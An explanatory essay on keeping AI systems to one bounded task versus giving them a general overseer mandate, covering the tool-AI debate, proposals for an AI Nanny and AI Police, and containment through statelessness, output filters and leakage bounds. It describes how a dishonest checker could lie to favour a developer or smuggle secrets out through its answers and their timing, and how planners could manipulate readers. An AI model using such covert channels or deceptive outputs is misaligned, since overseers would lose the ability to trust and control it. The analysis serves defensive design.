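# Bounded AI tools and general AI overseers: how a system can be kept to one task, and how that can be checked

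## What makes an AI system a tool, an agent or an overseer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they may do with their own results. A tool AI gives answers or plans to a person, who decides whether to act on them. For example, a route planner shows a driver the quickest road. An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal. A self-driving car is an agent because it works out a route and then follows it.

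Two further terms describe a system's job. A bounded system is an AI system limited, by design and by rule, to one specified task. A general overseer is an AI system with a broad, open-ended mandate to watch for dangers and prevent them. Here, "mandate" means the task and powers that a law, treaty or contract gives to a system and its operator. These terms are independent of the distinction between tools and agents. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is a tool but is not bounded, and a robot that only vacuums a living room is a bounded agent.

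The difference between bounded systems and general overseers matters because some writers have proposed using AI systems to help police AI. A system that checks one fact for an inspector is less worrying than one that is allowed to look anywhere and intervene. Whether anyone can keep a system to one task, and whether outsiders can confirm it, depends first on what can be limited about the system.

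### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate on AI risk. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning a powerful agent whose goals are safe for humanity. In one part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

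Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the result can ignore it or change a setting. Karnofsky explained the difference between a tool and an agent with two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from an existing set of data, which action would most increase a chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well.

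The idea was already a year old. In the correspondence of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, it takes the form of a short program. In plain words it runs:

```
goal = what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, goal)
    remember the action with the best score
report(best action)
```

Karnofsky pictured the prediction step as roughly human forecasting on better hardware, and thought it was the only step that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The data and the list of actions stay fixed. If more data would help, the program can recommend collecting it, and a person decides whether to do so. The last line reports the chosen action, broken into parts, and what the program expects at different times. If that line carried out the action instead of reporting it, the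 program would be an agent.

Tallinn argued that someone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a trivial outer loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and then takes it. In his example, the loop queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky, who had proposed the tool approach, thought Tallinn was probably right about the loop, though he was less sure that a program that only sends data could achieve as much as a well-funded human. He also granted that the tool would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. So even by his account, a tool's safety depends partly on who uses it and what they connect it to.

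In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, mainly objected that the short program hides the hard parts. No computer can go through every possible action, so a useful planner has to search cleverly, and the plan it finds will depend on how the search works as well as on what the user asked for. His small example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that could beat human experts at problems like this would need to do original computer science and write its own code. On this view, the planner already has the dangerous ability before anyone decides whether it should report its plan or carry it out.

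Yudkowsky also worried about the step in which the planner reports its plan to people. If the planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. If the designers then require plans that people can follow and believe, the program selects its output partly by its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of where that leads. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, receives a confident forecast of certain death, gives up and dies. The forecast was accurate, and it met the patient's request by ending the disease at no cost.

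Karnofsky responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply with a routine for using the program safely. The program computes a plan, prints it through a fixed procedure that has no goal of its own, and answers questions about the plan's effects in the same way. It contains no instructions for carrying anything out. People examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looks safe, and then carry it out by other means. They automate more of the process only once the program has reliably produced good plans. He thought this experimental approach was better than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

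Karnofsky had illustrated the routine with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody could read AIXI's plans. AIXI represents the world as a mixture of a huge number of programs that predict the next sensory signal, and nothing indicates what any of those programs is about. Yudkowsky added that even an honest list of a plan's effects requires knowing which effects people care about. A report on a plan to free up computer storage might not mention music, even if the plan would overwrite everyone's music. Karnofsky replied that people already manage the same difficulty with ordinary software. He could not understand Google Maps' raw calculations, but the map on the screen let him judge the result. Yudkowsky then cited the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were much harder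 to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for explaining them, and the exchange ended without agreement.

The two men were, I think it is fair to put it, arguing from different tasks.

Keeping a person in charge of the last step helps only to the extent that the person can judge the output, and judging it gets harder as the problem gets harder. A driver can check a route by looking at the map, and loses only a few minutes if the route is bad, but nobody can check a protein design by looking at it. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that people locate the problem in the AI that decides and acts, when it lies in the "actual raw difficulty of the search".

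Yudkowsky stated the argument most sharply in September 2021, in a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They considered a system that only writes plans for humans to look at. Yudkowsky held that it is "the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search". He argued that if a superintelligent system designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA strings straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

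Ngo argued that training decides which abilities a system acquires. A system that answers questions and seldom interacts with the physical world gains nothing from a long attention span, so it would probably not develop one. He expected AI to far exceed humans at understanding the world before it far exceeded them at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought the underlying skills were too closely related for one to get that far ahead of the other. But he allowed that a program that only proves theorems might plausibly surpass humans without being an agent, and that a program that analyses observations it had no part in producing is perhaps less dangerous than one that plans its own experiments. He objected that such programs could not do anything decisive enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. That objection is weak against a system whose only job is to check a record.

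Karnofsky's proposal has done poorly as a forecast. He wrote that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, and *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) treats this as a concrete prediction. By mid-2025 companies had released agents that operate computers and write software, and economic pressure favours more of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists several of these agents. Their release does not settle whether developers could build capable tools if they chose to or a rule required it.

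### Bostrom's four types

*Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide, summarises a finer division that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence*. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool, unlike the other three, is not directed at goals.

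Bostrom doubted that the types are as easy to rank by safety as they seem. Each type can more or less imitate the others, and a bad owner can still misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. His view of tools was close to Yudkowsky's. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, from the same reading group, interprets him as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal.

A general overseer would be a sovereign. In the early wording that Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky in 2011, sovereigns have "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world". But a sovereign need not be powerful. According to the reading-group guide, an AI that works in an office and never takes over anything would also count as one. An oracle could do far more damage than that office AI if the police arrested everyone it named.

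### Four things to limit

LawZero, a research organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a matter of degree instead of sorting AI systems into types. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three components.

Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world, such as through network access, tools, accounts and machines. A weighing scale has almost none, since it can only show a number, and a chess-playing robot can only make the moves of the game. A language model connected to the internet has many more, since it can email people, search databases and run programs.

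Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, though doubling the weight of one class in training gives it a preference. A language model that has learned only to predict human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but developers can easily make it goal-directed through further training or the software they build around it.

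Intelligence, the third component, covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. Their design keeps intelligence high and the other two low.

"Substantially" is the strongest word that is reasonable here. A highly intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, but it would also be useless, because even an answer that someone reads is an affordance. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of the retyped email. A system with no goals of its own can still serve its user's goals, and the LawZero team accept that access to their system would need to be restricted and regulated.

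The fourth thing to limit is a system's mandate, which consists of rules and of what people do with the system's answers. An engineer can in principle examine the other three, affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, because they belong to the system and its technical surroundings. But a legislature can widen the mandate overnight without anyone changing the software.

Limiting one of the four does not change the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as how far a system is designed to run without its user's involvement, and compares two agents. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The other has many tools and stops to ask for approval. The calculator agent has fewer affordances and more autonomy. Similarly, cutting a system's network connection does not make it less intelligent, and a contract that restricts a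 general-purpose model to reading invoices does not remove its ability to write malicious code. Training a system to be a neutral predictor does not restrict which questions a government may ask it.

### The compute checker

Suppose several countries agree to cap the computing power a developer may use in one training run, the long calculation through which an AI model learns from data. They want an AI system, the compute checker, to read data-centre records and report whether a run exceeded the cap. The compute checker could take two very different forms.

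| What can be limited | Bounded version | Overseer version |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Reads the records it receives and returns "within limit", "over limit" or "unclear" | Searches networks, demands further data and shuts down machines |
| Goal-directedness | Training rewards accurate answers about the records | Training rewards preventing dangerous AI development |
| Intelligence | Enough to interpret the records and notice inconsistencies | Enough to judge what is dangerous and to outwit people who hide it |
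| Mandate | One question about one limit; human inspectors decide what follows | May investigate anyone and stop whatever it judges dangerous |

The bounded version is stricter than Karnofsky's tool, which explains its plan and answers questions about it. The bounded system proposes no plan and can give only three answers, so it has almost no way to persuade anyone. But inspectors can't see its reasons, so they have to trust the answer or find another way to check it. Even a short answer can be dishonest. If training had somehow left the system with a preference for one developer, it could favor that developer by falsely answering "within limit".

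Many intermediate versions are possible, because each row of the table can change separately. The countries might run the bounded version on the same general-purpose model as the overseer version, and rely on the narrow output to contain abilities the task doesn't need. Or they might keep the model, the records and the three answers the same, but pass a rule that an answer of "over limit" cuts the power to the data centre without an inspector's decision.

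## Proposals for a general AI overseer

People who propose a general overseer want protection against dangerous technologies of every kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. That aim is wider than enforcing one limit on computing power, which does not require an AI that can search networks and shut down machines.

### The argument from a vulnerable world

The most careful form of the argument concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

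His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, physicists could keep the discovery secret only until others made it again, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

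Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

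Black balls could do their damage in several ways, and the remedies differ.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, in every country |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Global governance |
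| Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| A technology has a hidden danger that responsible users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided nobody careless follows |

Bostrom sees little promise in two other solutions. Stopping technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and changing people's motives would not reduce the risk enough. Halving the number of people willing to use a weapon of mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person would be enough to cause a disaster with some weapons.

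Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. To stop them all, states would need to notice the preparations. He imagines a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each wearer is doing and passes suspicious scenes to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

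The AI in this scheme is a tool, since an officer decides what to do. But it is hardly bounded, because its task covers almost everything anyone does.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, says almost nothing about the drawbacks of mass surveillance because he considers them well known, and does not judge the overall balance of benefits and drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

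### What single-task tools would miss

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a machine that makes it. But he thinks such measures would protect against "only special subsets of scenarios".

A single-task tool can look only for a danger that someone has already described. A tool that tracked uranium could have exposed a bomb project in the 1940s, but it would have missed the bombs in Bostrom's alternative history, which people could make from batteries and scraps of metal. Similarly, if a developer discovered how to build a dangerous AI with a tenth of the usual computing power, the compute checker would correctly report "within limit".

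Several tools can also miss a danger that shows up only when their records are combined. Suppose one tool checks training runs, another screens DNA orders and a third tracks sales of laboratory equipment. A group trains a biology model just under the computing cap, splits its DNA order among several suppliers and buys its equipment second-hand. Each tool checks only its own records, which give no cause for alarm. An overseer with all the records could link the training run and the purchases to the same group.

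Another gap is geographical, since a perfectly safe system in one laboratory does not stop a reckless laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous one. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Similarly, the compute checker covers only the countries that agree to use it.

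Another argument for a general overseer is the need for speed. According to Bostrom, the world might in a bad case have only hours or days to respond after a dangerous discovery becomes public. Governments could not design a new tool and agree on its mandate in that time. Faster research would make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. A treaty that took those few years to negotiate would be finished only after all that progress had happened.

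A fixed set of single-task tools would therefore leave gaps, but a committee of human experts could hold the broad mandate to look for them and commission a new tool for each one. This would be too slow for a danger that arrives within hours but fast enough for one that takes a year to build. An AI overseer with permission to look everywhere would still need the ability to recognise a danger that nobody had described to it. Proponents expect its intelligence to provide that ability, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself argues that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems.

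### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out the best-known design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted an eventual Singularity, a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, but thought humanity needed time to work out how to have a good one. His overseer would provide that time and then step down, like a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up.

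Goertzel's argument rests on five premises. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. Individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less skill and fewer resources. People are becoming less able to monitor dangerous technology. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. A permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. The last premise is a value judgement, and the other four are factual claims that he considered likely but not certain.

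Goertzel called the Nanny's intelligence only "somewhat above the human level", but he also said it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would need to be much more intelligent than people to recognise and stop those who were secretly building something smarter. He compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

The Nanny would be connected to powerful online and physical surveillance systems around the world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems of homes and other buildings.

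The Nanny's software would choose the actions it calculated would best serve an explicit list of goals. The list would make it strongly reluctant to change its goals, to alter its own intelligence quickly, or to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misreading its instructions. It would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

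Parts of this list are broader than they first appear. The rule about majority opposition involves no vote, so the Nanny would have to predict what people would think of actions they had never heard of. The rule about dangerous technologies protects the Nanny's ability to do its job, so the rule could cover a device that jams surveillance cameras even if it harmed nobody.

Goertzel himself disliked the idea. He compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary, and asked readers to analyse the proposal and look for better ones before anyone tried to build it.

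### Turchin's police force of narrow AIs

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, thought Goertzel's Nanny would be too intelligent to control easily. His *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a global surveillance system that uses narrow AI, meaning programs that are very good at particular tasks but can't solve problems in general. Their power would come from enormous amounts of data and the resources of a state. He models the system partly on Palantir, software that searches large databases for hidden connections between people. Police in New Orleans used Palantir to identify potential offenders, whom they then watched more closely.

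Turchin calls his proposal "AI Police". It would identify every research centre capable of building a superintelligent AI and install monitoring there to look for early signs of banned work. He expects it to do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps in coverage.

Someone would first need the power to install the overseer everywhere. In the route Turchin considers most logical, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over the country's rivals, for instance by breaking all their codes. This advantage might last no more than a year. The superpower then takes over the world, sets up the AI Police, and either bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

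He says he does not recommend this plan. A superpower that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. He would much rather see all countries form a committee at the United Nations to prevent global risks, though he thinks the committee would also need AI Police. Goertzel faced the same difficulty and accepted that either one party would have to impose his Nanny on everyone else or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely.

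Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of AI Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large international system that relies on stored knowledge and data, the third is a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues hope for a "Goldilocks" path, on which the overseer is strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. Such a path may be hard to find, because the overseer has to outwit people trying to evade it, who may have capable AI of their own.

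### Alignment, shared faults and the handover

An overseer is meant to give people time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. But an AI in control of the world's robots would need to be aligned from the start. The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon criticised Goertzel's proposal for this reason. According to Turchin and colleagues, they argued that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

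Goertzel disagreed. He thought the hardest part of alignment is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent, and the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from rewriting itself in this way. He also saw no reason for it to become greedy. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general.

This reply deals with goals that change, but the original goals might be wrong. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to this problem, since the Nanny could misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it was misinterpreting things. His optimism also depended on the kind of AI that people would build. He expected programs with explicitly written goals, and thought the problem might be more serious in a brain-like system whose workings its designers understood poorly. The objection is stronger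 today than it was in 2011, because developers now train the leading AI models on data and have a limited understanding of what goes on inside them.

Turchin's proposal avoids the problem by not using general intelligence, but a worldwide mandate may bring the problem back. To find banned research anywhere, the AI Police would need programs that read messages, track equipment and predict what people will do. Someone or something would also have to combine the results and decide where to look next, which is a general task. The programs can remain tools if people do this task, and the main danger is then how those people choose to use them. If software does it, the whole system is an agent with an open-ended mandate, even if every part is narrow.

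Turchin and colleagues raise a similar concern about the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to provide superintelligent abilities through many separate, narrow services. These services could carry out the surveillance needed to stop dangerous AI, but they might eventually become dangerous agents or create them, because agents can be more efficient than tools.

Turchin also recognises a dilemma that would remain after the takeover. A world government that refused to develop more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, but a government that developed such AI would again have to work out how to control it.

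A fault in a global overseer would have effects everywhere at once. Goertzel considered the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answered only "Oops." Turchin worries about a blind spot at the centre of the system and wonders whether a decentralised network could do the work instead. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that each should see only the information it needs. This would make it harder for one party to misuse the system, but it would not correct a flaw in software they all rely on.

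Single-task tools can share faults too. If every country ran the same compute checker, one error could give them all the same wrong answer. But the damage would be easier to limit, because the answer would concern a single rule and the checker could not stop inspectors from correcting the error.

The handover is the weakest part of Goertzel's design. He called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary and suggested launching the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if nobody had found a safe way forward by then. Enough repeats would amount to the very long constraint on technology that he rejects in his fifth premise. The abstract of Goertzel's *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) even includes a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally". A fixed date would also leave people waiting another 180 years if a solution were found after 20. Goertzel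 replied that they would be having a good time and could be patient.

The Nanny's goals also conflict. It must hand over control to a more intelligent AI, but until then it must prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI is clearly one. Researchers would have to develop the successor under the supervision of the system it is meant to replace.

### False alarms

Even an overseer with the right goals would make mistakes, and it would make more of them the more people or places it watched. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent cases. It would flag about 8 million innocent people if it watched 8 billion, but only about 10 innocent data centres if it checked 10,000.

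The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare offenders are. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million gives 8,000 would-be destroyers. This example assumes that 10 data centres are breaking the limit and that both systems catch every offender.

| | Overseer watching everyone | Compute checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cases watched | 8 billion people | 10,000 data centres |
| False alarms at 0.1% | 8 million | 10 |
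| Real offenders | 8,000 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | About 0.1% | About 50% |

The overseer flags 1,000 innocent people for every real offender. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been lost, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. The overseer would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.01% to reach even that ratio.

In Bostrom's scheme, an officer looks at the scene after the system flags someone, so a flag need not lead to an arrest. If the system flagged 8 million innocent people every day and each review took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could do the reviews, and the average person would come under suspicion about once every three years. False alarms at this rate would therefore not make the scheme impractical, though officers who saw so few real plotters might start to dismiss every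 alarm. With the same error rate, an overseer that sent robots without waiting for a review would wrongly intervene against millions of people every day.

European Union proposals to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material have led to a similar dispute. Global Village Space's *Controversial EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material* reports that experts warned even a 0.1% error rate would produce millions of false alarms a day, given some 140 billion daily messages on services such as WhatsApp. At that rate, scanning every one of those messages would produce about 140 million false alarms a day. TU Darmstadt's *Chat Control* (2025) describes an open letter from September 2025 in which more than 450 scientists argued that the proposed technologies generate many false positives and are easy to evade.

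The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answers academics who made the same argument. It points out that critics also gave this warning about PhotoDNA, an image-scanning program, and that the many false alarms they predicted never came. That is good evidence against assuming a high error rate for every scanner. But PhotoDNA compares images with a list of known ones, which makes it more like the compute checker than an overseer, which would have no such list of the unforeseen dangers it was looking for.

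The comparison between people and data centres also unfairly favours the compute checker in some respects. It counts false alarms but ignores the dangers that each system misses. The compute checker would not detect someone making a pathogen in a biology laboratory, training an AI on computers scattered outside the registered data centres, or stealing a finished model and misusing it. False alarms also differ in severity. Most people flagged by the overseer might lose a few minutes, while a false accusation against a data centre could stop an expensive project or start a dispute between governments.

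Assuming the same error rate for both systems probably favours the overseer, because comparing records with a fixed limit should be easier than judging whether a stranger's behaviour is suspicious.

How well inspection can work depends largely on whether making something dangerous requires a few sites that inspectors can find. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 computer chip factories worldwide and put the number of large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites in the thousands. They cautioned that the chips already in circulation might be enough to build a dangerous AI. If a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would have no short list of places to check.

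## Limiting what the system can see, remember and send out

A developer can train a model to read data-centre records and give one of three answers, but training does not guarantee that the model will do nothing else. A more dependable method is to have other software decide which records reach the model, wipe its memory after each use and block any output that is not on an approved list. These limits hold even if the model is dishonest or an attacker has tricked it, provided that the hardware and software that enforce them work.

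Statelessness means that a system keeps nothing from one use to the next. Information flow control means that hardware or software outside the model enforces fixed rules on what data may enter and leave the system.

### The Trusted Capable Model Environment

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a design called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It serves people who want a joint answer without showing each other their data.

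Their first example is an old puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to reveal a figure. They begin by agreeing on four things:

- **The model**, for instance Gemma, an open model from Google.
- **The prompt**, which instructs the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise.
- **The permitted inputs.** A and B must each be a whole number that fits in 32 binary digits.
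- **The permitted outputs**, which are "first" and "second".

Each millionaire then sends a figure to the environment over an encrypted connection. Software checks that both figures have the right form and inserts them into the prompt. A filter releases the model's answer only if it is one of the two approved words, so it would block an answer that gave the second millionaire's fortune. The environment then erases everything, so that nobody can extract the figures later and the model cannot treat either person differently because of an earlier visit.

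Shumailov and colleagues also require that the parties can verify all this, and that the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task. They illustrate the ideal with an imaginary chip that has an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and let it output only a number from 1 to 10.

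Shumailov and colleagues thought that people could build a version of this with trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. But the leading AI chips of early 2025 had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so an operator would have to switch them off and on again between uses.

Cryptographers solved the millionaires' puzzle in the 1980s with methods that rest on mathematical proofs, and Shumailov and colleagues accept that those methods suit it better than an AI model does. But the cryptographic methods need a precisely defined calculation, and become impractical for a question about a pile of emails and computer code. A language model can handle such material, though the parties then have to rely on less rigorous assumptions about the model and its surroundings.

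One of their other examples is close to the compute checker. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, but the company doesn't want its secrets to leak. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt. The model can read the company's code and database but can't change them, and it can output only "YES" or "NO". The compute checker reads records of training runs instead of passwords and has three possible answers instead of two.

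### A working version

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a similar system, but theirs can answer in sentences. There is therefore no list of approved answers, and the system has to recognise secrets and remove them.

Duddu and He train the main model to resist leaking secrets. During training, an algorithm disturbs the model's internal calculations in the way most likely to make it reveal protected words, and the model learns to withhold them anyway. A second language model then checks each answer for secrets, including paraphrased ones. If it finds any, a third model rewrites the answer without them. The main model runs in a trusted execution environment. The hardware produces attestation, which is signed evidence of which program it is running.

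Duddu and He tried three applications, each with three small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, several people ask questions about one person's private document. In the second, several people learn which categories their private collections have in common. For example, hospitals could learn that they all prescribe anticoagulants without sharing their lists of drugs. In the third, people query a private database without revealing which records they are asking about.

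The table gives the range across the three models, before and after Duddu and He added their protections. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answers match the correct ones. Leakage is the share of answers to attackers' questions that revealed protected information, even in paraphrase.

| | Private document | Shared categories | Private database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.64–0.81 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 |
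| Accuracy after | 0.62–0.80 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Leakage before | 59–100% | 49–100% | 80–100% |
| Leakage after | 1–3% | 2–4% | 0–3% |
| Loss on general knowledge and reasoning tests | 0.6–5.3 points | 2.1–4.7 points | 2.4–4.5 points |
| Time added by hardware attestation | 0.07–0.13% | 0.05–0.18% | 0.02–0.03% |

A second kind of attack was a request for the models to describe or spell out a secret indirectly. Leakage under this attack fell from 15–100% to 1–5%. Most accuracy scores barely changed, but one model's score on shared categories dropped from 0.78 to 0.64.

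The checks on answers take much longer than the attestation. A model takes 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite adds another 29.4 seconds. These delays would hardly matter to an inspector who runs one check a month, but they would annoy chatbot users.

Protecting the private database adds the most overhead. Even if nobody can read the records, someone who watches which ones the system opens can guess what a question was about. The system therefore reads every record in a fixed order for every question. With this method, an observer who guessed at a relevant record was right 5% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary search. But the overhead grew from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80, and Duddu and He consider it too high for databases of more than 100,000 records.

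The leakage figures are also lower bounds. They cover only the names, places, dates and contact details that an automatic detector had already marked as sensitive, and the system doesn't protect secrets the detector missed. The monitor caught between 75 and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and model, so a cleverer attack might do better than the ones Duddu and He tried. The millionaires' filter doesn't have this weakness, because it only compares an answer with two words and doesn't depend on recognizing secrets.

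### How much three answers can carry

Limiting a system to a short list of approved answers makes it possible to calculate the most it can leak. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a short proof that one run of a program with N possible outputs can reveal at most log₂(N) bits about its secret input. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An observer can learn no more from an output than their uncertainty about what it would be, and that uncertainty is at most log₂(N), reached when all N outputs are equally likely. For example, *NIFuzz* (2025) calculates that a program with four possible outputs can leak log₂(4) = 2 bits.

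The compute checker has three possible answers, so each can carry at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A series of 1,000 answers can therefore carry at most about 1,585 bits, enough for 198 characters of plain text at one byte each.

This protects large secrets better than short ones. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, so smuggling it out through the compute checker would take about 81 billion answers. A 256-bit encryption key would take only 162. Countries that wanted to protect short secrets would have to keep them out of the records or limit the number of checks.

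An honest system would normally leak much less than the maximum. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) illustrates this with a program that checks a random 64-bit password. A reply could carry up to one bit, since there are only two possibilities, but a guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the average reply reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If 99% of the compute checker's answers were "within limit" and the rest were split evenly between "over limit" and "unclear", a thousand answers would carry about 91 bits, or 11 bytes. A dishonest model could reach the full 198 bytes only by giving all three answers equally often, and inspectors would surely notice if two-thirds of data centres were suddenly "over limit" or "unclear".

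Erasing the checker's memory limits which records an answer can reveal anything about, whereas the short list limits how much the answer can reveal. A checker that kept last year's records could leak them through this year's answers. It could also send a long message in many small pieces, because it could keep track of which piece came next. A stateless checker could do this only if something in the records, such as the date, indicated which piece to send.

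The calculation counts everything an observer can tell apart, including when an answer arrives. Suppose the model can influence this timing, and an observer can tell in which second of a minute the answer arrives. Three possible answers at 60 possible times make 180 possible outputs, so each output can carry about 7.5 bits. A thousand answers could then carry 936 bytes, almost five times as much as before. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model produce the same amount of text every time, padding short answers. More simply, the compute checker could release all its answers at noon.

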